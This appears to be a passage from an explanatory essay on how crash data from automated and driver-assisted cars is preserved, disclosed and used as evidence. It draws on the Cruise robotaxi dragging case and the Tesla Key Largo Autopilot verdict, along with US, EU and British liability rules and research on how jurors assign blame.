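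Police can seize the car, and federal agencies can demand records from the company. An injured person usually has to sue first and then request the records through discovery, the stage of a civil case in which each side must hand over relevant material the other asks for. Someone who doesn't know what data the car saves may not know what to request.

A legal right to a file is also of little use if only the manufacturer can read it. Fortune (2018) reported on a fatal crash in which a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California. The car's data was in a format that only Tesla could read, so the investigators depended on the company they were investigating to interpret it.

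### The robotaxi that moved off again

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told officials, and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

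Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines. These are the main events:

| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal; the car is travelling at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane; the car has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
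| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane; the car is 6.55 metres from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The software compared each predicted path with the car's own plan. It never checked whether the Nissan and the woman might hit each other, even though it was tracking both.

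After the impact, the collision detector used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to determine which side of the car had been hit. The lidar sensors that supplied these positions detected little of the woman except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The detector therefore placed her beside the car and reported a side impact. Cruise's software treated a side impact as less serious than a frontal one, so it directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

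The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept driving. It began its final stop only after the woman's body interfered with a rear wheel and made the wheel-speed readings disagree.

Exponent called the mistaken side-impact classification the root cause of the second movement and the map error a contributing factor. By its account, correcting either error would apparently have prevented that movement. Both therefore meet the but-for test for causation, and the different labels reflect Exponent's judgement about which mattered more.

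Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman points out that software can work as designed and still be inadequate. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed.

Exponent also compared the car with a human driver. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and about 1.1 seconds to brake. Together these exceed the 2.9 seconds available after the Nissan hit the woman, which supports Exponent's conclusion that a reasonable person probably couldn't have avoided her. A computer reacts faster, though, and Exponent calculated that a braking request 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. Its summary nevertheless says that the collision "may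 not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman, two seconds earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and a regulator who read only the summary would see only the one that favours Cruise.

Exponent relied on data from Cruise, examined it in Cruise's viewing program and said it could not guarantee that the data was accurate or complete, though it described its work as independent. The public version of its reconstruction has whole pages blacked out, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The police had also let Cruise take the car back to its own building instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that ended before the dragging.

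### What Cruise told officials

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging. The company then met several government agencies, planning to play a 45-second video of the whole incident and answer questions. A poor internet connection disrupted the video in three of the meetings. In the one with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, the presenter also paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. City transport, police and fire officials, who had a good connection, noticed the dragging themselves and asked about it.

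Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) didn't receive a copy for ten days. The first written report to NHTSA had to cover events before, during and after the crash, but it left out that the car had dragged the woman forward. The paralegal who drafted it didn't know about the dragging. In the ten-day report, Cruise said there were no updates. It disclosed the dragging only in a third report, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

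California's rules also had a gap. The state's crash form asked for a written narrative, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars on a testing permit. The car in the crash was on a deployment permit, which allows a company to offer driverless service to the public, so Cruise didn't file the form.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty. According to NHTSA's consent order, the company reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four more of them.

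Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It argued that a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have sent NHTSA the video the same day. Federal prosecutors nonetheless charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and the company accepted responsibility, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of supervision, during which prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement.

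The law firm's factual account deserves weight because it is detailed and often damaging to Cruise, the firm's client. The firm's conclusion about intent deserves less weight, because Cruise was paying for the review and the firm had not interviewed the regulators.

### Crash reports and what the public can read

NHTSA's Standing General Order still requires companies to report crashes in which an automated system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death or a pedestrian, and they report many minor ones monthly. Each report contains the company's own description of the crash, so investigators can use it as a lead, but it is a poor substitute for the car's log.

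Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold parts of a report from the public as confidential business information. Tesla did this with its robotaxi crash narratives until May 2026, when it allowed them to be published. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, citing TechCrunch, describes two crashes in Austin, Texas, in which remote employees were driving. One drove over a kerb and into a metal fence in July 2025, and another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph in January 2026.

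Without the narratives, a reader could easily have blamed the driving network for both incidents. The fact that a person was driving does not seem to be a trade secret. The narratives also reveal a different problem, which is that someone has to judge whether Tesla's remote driving was safe.

The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that government reports on Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County omitted locations and other details. Sceptics quoted in the article warn that companies have an incentive to underreport or misclassify crashes. A regulator can check for this only by comparing the reports with logs, police records and hospital data.

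### The missing snapshot from Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

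*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, describes the dispute over data. Immediately after the impact, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers, including what its cameras had detected. The servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One ran the central screen, and the other, the Autopilot unit, held the snapshot. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and said the data was corrupted. He later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that account after finding conflicting evidence, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data on the day of the inspection.

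Switching on such a computer is risky because software updates or other automatic tasks may overwrite files that are waiting for deletion. When the claimants recovered both units from the police in 2024, Tesla proposed powering up the Autopilot unit to see what it contained. The claimants' technical adviser, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected. After negotiations, he worked on a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the stored data that includes deleted files. Within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot on the night of the crash.

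Tesla told the jury that it had thought it did not have the data but later found that it did. A Tesla software manager testified that someone at the company had probably deliberately deleted the central copy. Thadani and Siddiqui also report that Tesla later said the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with that testimony. The judge, Beth Bloom, did not find sufficient evidence that the failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered Tesla to pay what the claimants had spent recovering it.

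That outcome fits how American federal courts treat lost electronic evidence. If a party loses data through carelessness and nothing can replace it, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can impose the harshest measures, such as telling jurors to assume the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of the data. This intent is hard to prove when the same party controls the records of how the data was lost.

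The claimants succeeded partly because the police had kept the computers for five years. In the Cruise case, the car went back to the company within hours. A signed log can reveal later editing, but investigators still need physical custody if the only surviving copy is in the car.

### One video, two arguments

The hacker turned the recovered data into a video showing what the car had detected. In one frame, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) ahead, or about 1.9 seconds away at 62 mph. In a later frame, it detects a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) ahead, or about 1.3 seconds away at the same speed. The video also shows the car planning a path straight through the parked vehicle.

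The claimants argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla's lawyer used the same video to argue that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react. That argument depends mostly on evidence other than the video. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which would have given him about 11 seconds to react. A driver who looked up only when the car detected the parked vehicle would probably still have crashed.

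The car could have reduced the force of the impact, though. If it had begun braking at 8 metres per second squared half a second after detecting the parked vehicle at 170 feet, it would have hit the vehicle at about 28 mph instead of 62. That calculation doesn't establish that the emergency brakes should have worked. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the two sides disagreed about whether McGee's use of the accelerator had disabled automatic braking, and the claimants' engineering expert had not firmly concluded that the braking should have activated.

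### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla owes $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. The compensation, which depends on how the jury divided fault, is therefore less than a fifth of what Tesla owes.

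Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict and called the argument about the missing data irrelevant. It also argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Bloom denied the request in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July, it and other industry groups filed a brief arguing that the law should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues against the $200 million in punitive damages on the ground that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

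Tesla is right that losing a file in 2019 can't have caused the crash. But what happened to the file can still matter to a jury deciding how far to trust the company's account of the evidence. It is hard to keep jurors from treating poor handling of data as proof that the car was defective, and an outsider can't tell from the verdict whether they did.

### What different claims need from the same log

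To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Product liability is mainly about the product, and a claimant can win without proving that anyone was careless. In the Key Largo case, the judge dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, so only defective design and failure to warn went to trial, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025).

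The same car's data bears on these claims in different ways:

| Claim | Main question | Relevant data from Key Largo |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | What did the company know, and did it act reasonably? | 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months |
| Design defect | Was the design unreasonably dangerous? | The car detected obstacles but gave no audible warning and didn't brake; Autopilot could run on a rural road |
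| Failure to warn | Were the warnings adequate? | A visual alert 66 seconds before the crash said cruise control would not brake |
| Manufacturing defect | Did this car differ from its design? | Software version, sensor condition and calibration |

After repeated warnings, a strikeout stopped McGee from using Autopilot, but he could restore it by putting the car in park and then back into drive. One strikeout may show only that he was careless, but a record of 23 also suggests that Tesla had enough information to notice that its safeguard wasn't changing his behaviour. Data from the few seconds before the crash could not have shown this, so a claimant may need months of data.

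A negligence claim over a driving network would depend on matters such as how the company chose its training data and who approved the threshold for a monitor. A design claim would more often depend on altered replays, because many American courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. Evidence of a manufacturing defect might be as simple as a fingerprint showing that the car was running the wrong weights.

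Under American evidence law, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after a crash to prove negligence or a defect, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. If Uber's improved software had come up in a trial over the Tempe crash, this rule could have kept it from the jury on those questions. The judge could still have admitted it if Uber had denied that such a repair was feasible. A claimant's expert can avoid the rule by testing an alternative that was available before the crash.

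The type of claim also affects how much data people need. *When Engineering Meets Economics* (Di, Dawid and Muehlheusser) distinguishes controlling an agent's behaviour, which requires close monitoring, from controlling outcomes, which are easier to measure. Similarly, if a company is liable for any crash that its software causes, the claimant may need little more than proof that the software was driving. If liability depends on whether the company acted reasonably, both sides have much more to investigate.

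### Getting machine evidence before a jury

A party that offers a log in an American court must show that the log is what the party says it is, for example through signatures or testimony from the person who copied it. If an expert interprets the log, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also applies. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably.

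A party could try to avoid these requirements by offering a program's output without an expert witness. To close this gap, the federal judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. Machine-generated evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standards whenever the same evidence from a human witness would. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule is not in force, and under the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

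A judge applying the proposal would need to ask what the output is supposed to prove. Suppose a log contains the entry "pedestrian, 35 metres". If a lawyer offers it to show that the software detected a pedestrian, the entry is direct evidence of what the software computed, and the main question is whether the log is authentic. If the lawyer offers it to show that a pedestrian really was 35 metres away, the detector's accuracy matters too.

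The distinction is even more important for written reasons, which may have had no influence on the driving. A program's printout of "no traffic violation" is close to an expert opinion, since an engineer chose the program's thresholds. Rule 707 would let a judge exclude such a printout if nobody could show that the method was reliable, but it would not help a claimant who never obtained the log.

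### Europe's presumptions and Britain's inspectors

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with that problem more directly. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older cars generally stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product.

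A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form people can understand, so unreadable binary files might not be enough.

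The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes the causal link. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

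Under these rules, the Key Largo claimants could have asked for a presumption of defect when Tesla failed to produce the snapshot, without having to prove that Tesla had hidden anything. Tesla could have replied that it had to disclose only evidence at its disposal and that it believed it no longer had the file. Courts will have to decide how hard a company must search. The presumption for complex products could matter most with end-to-end networks, because a claimant may receive all of the network's weights and still be unable to identify a defect.

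Carmakers can reasonably object that a complex product isn't necessarily defective. The directive partly meets this objection by requiring the claimant to show that a defect is likely. A manufacturer could then rebut the presumption with a good replay showing that the software responded properly and something else caused the crash.

In Great Britain, the injured person may not need to prove a defect. Under a 2018 act, the insurer of a self-driving car generally pays for an accident that the car causes while driving itself, and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The injured person's claim therefore requires proof that the car was driving itself and caused the accident. The insurer and the manufacturer, who can both afford experts, argue over the harder technical questions.

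The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for government inspectors with powers to enter premises, examine vehicles and demand information. Their job is to identify and reduce risks, not to decide blame or liability. The act also makes it an offence for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold safety information from them, and a more serious offence applies if someone is killed or badly injured. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

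Inspectors could collect a car before its maker does and read its data without waiting for a lawsuit. But if their findings stay separate from questions of liability, an injured person may have to obtain the same evidence again.

### How people assign blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine, but they blamed the machine less when both did. The Key Largo jury's split of 67% to 33% fits this pattern, though one verdict can't confirm it.

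Other experiments suggest that people are harder on automation. In *Blame attribution asymmetry in human–automation cooperation* (2022), Liu and Du ran four experiments, with 1,045 participants in total, on similar crashes caused by either a person or an automated system. Participants judged the automated system's crash more severely, assigned more blame to the system and its makers, and thought the victim should receive more compensation.

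*Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports three experiments, with 5,091 participants in total, on crashes in which a car was not at fault. When that car was self-driving, participants more readily imagined how it could have avoided the crash, and they held its maker more liable than a human driver in the same position.

These results are compatible because the first study compares two parties who both made mistakes in one crash, while the others compare separate crashes. A careless driver like McGee may draw blame away from the software, but a robotaxi has no driver to share it. The last result also suggests that counterfactual questions can bias jurors. If an expert shows them ten ways the automated car could have avoided a crash, but none for the human driver who caused it, they may blame the car more just because of the questions the expert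 chose.

There is less evidence that explanations change blame. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 participants. An AI system's explainability did not affect how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. The studies weren't mock trials over a car's log, so a specific reason, such as "slowing for the pedestrian", could still influence jurors.

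Animations can influence jurors. Kassin and Dunn (1997) showed mock jurors a dispute over whether a man had fallen from a building or jumped. A neutral animation led to verdicts that matched the physical evidence more closely, while one that favoured a side led to judgements that contradicted that evidence. Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson (2006) found that animation affected verdicts about a plane crash but not about a car crash, perhaps because people already know what a car crash looks like. People have much less experience of what a car's software detects.

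Playback speed also affects how viewers judge a video. In four experiments, Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016) found that slow motion made violent acts look more intentional, partly because viewers felt that the person had more time to act. Cruise showed journalists a slowed-down video that ended before its car hit the woman. In slow motion, the 0.78 seconds she lay in front of the car could look like plenty of time to brake.

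The size of any effect in court is uncertain because most participants in such studies judge short, invented cases alone, while real jurors hear cross-examination and deliberate together. Still, the precautions take little effort. A judge can require the original recording at normal speed alongside any edited version, and ask the expert to identify everything that the software or an animator added.

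### Secrecy, privacy and access

Manufacturers have good reasons not to publish everything. A driving network's weights can cost a lot to produce, and a rival who obtained them could copy the product. Attackers could search the code for weaknesses. Camera recordings raise privacy concerns because they show passers-by, passengers and homes. Companies may also record less if they expect every file to be used in a lawsuit, although rules that require recording reduce that risk.

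Claimants usually can't reconstruct the decision without the company's data, and they can't tell whether the company has given them all of it. The claimants in Key Largo spent years without a file that Tesla had received within moments of the crash. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't extract the same data from a car that crashed today. Better security protects owners from thieves and hackers but makes independent recovery harder, so the law needs to give claimants another way to get the data.

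A company's case for secrecy is weakest for the recording of the claimant's own crash and a plain description of what happened. It is stronger for source code, weights, and footage of uninvolved people. A court can therefore order the company to hand over the recording while placing tighter limits on access to the software.

American courts already restrict access to confidential evidence in software disputes. A judge issues a protective order that limits who may see the material and for what purpose, and sometimes bars the other side's employees from seeing it. Experts often review source code on an offline computer in a supervised room, and can print only a limited number of pages. Reading a driving network's weights explains little, so an expert would also need suitable hardware, the original software and permission to run new tests.

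These arrangements can also obstruct a case, partly because renting specialised computers is expensive. If the company supervises the room, it may learn from the tests which theory the claimant's expert is pursuing. A judge can reduce this risk by keeping the test records from the company until the expert has submitted a report. A protective order may also keep a dangerous fault secret after the parties settle, and a judge can reduce that risk by allowing safety information to go to regulators.

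A court can instead appoint its own expert, who could hold the software and use a tool such as soid to answer questions from both sides. American judges have this power but seldom use it, partly because jurors may give a neutral expert's opinion too much weight. An appointed expert may also have worked for the industry, and a single expert can be wrong, so both sides should be able to pay their own experts to challenge the method.

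Before anyone tries to read the data, the police or a neutral examiner should take custody of the car's computers, keep them switched off, and make forensic copies for both sides. The company should also have to preserve the copy on its servers, the car's exact software version, and any records of deleted data. In the Key Largo case, an order that covered only the car would have missed the copy of the snapshot on Tesla's servers.
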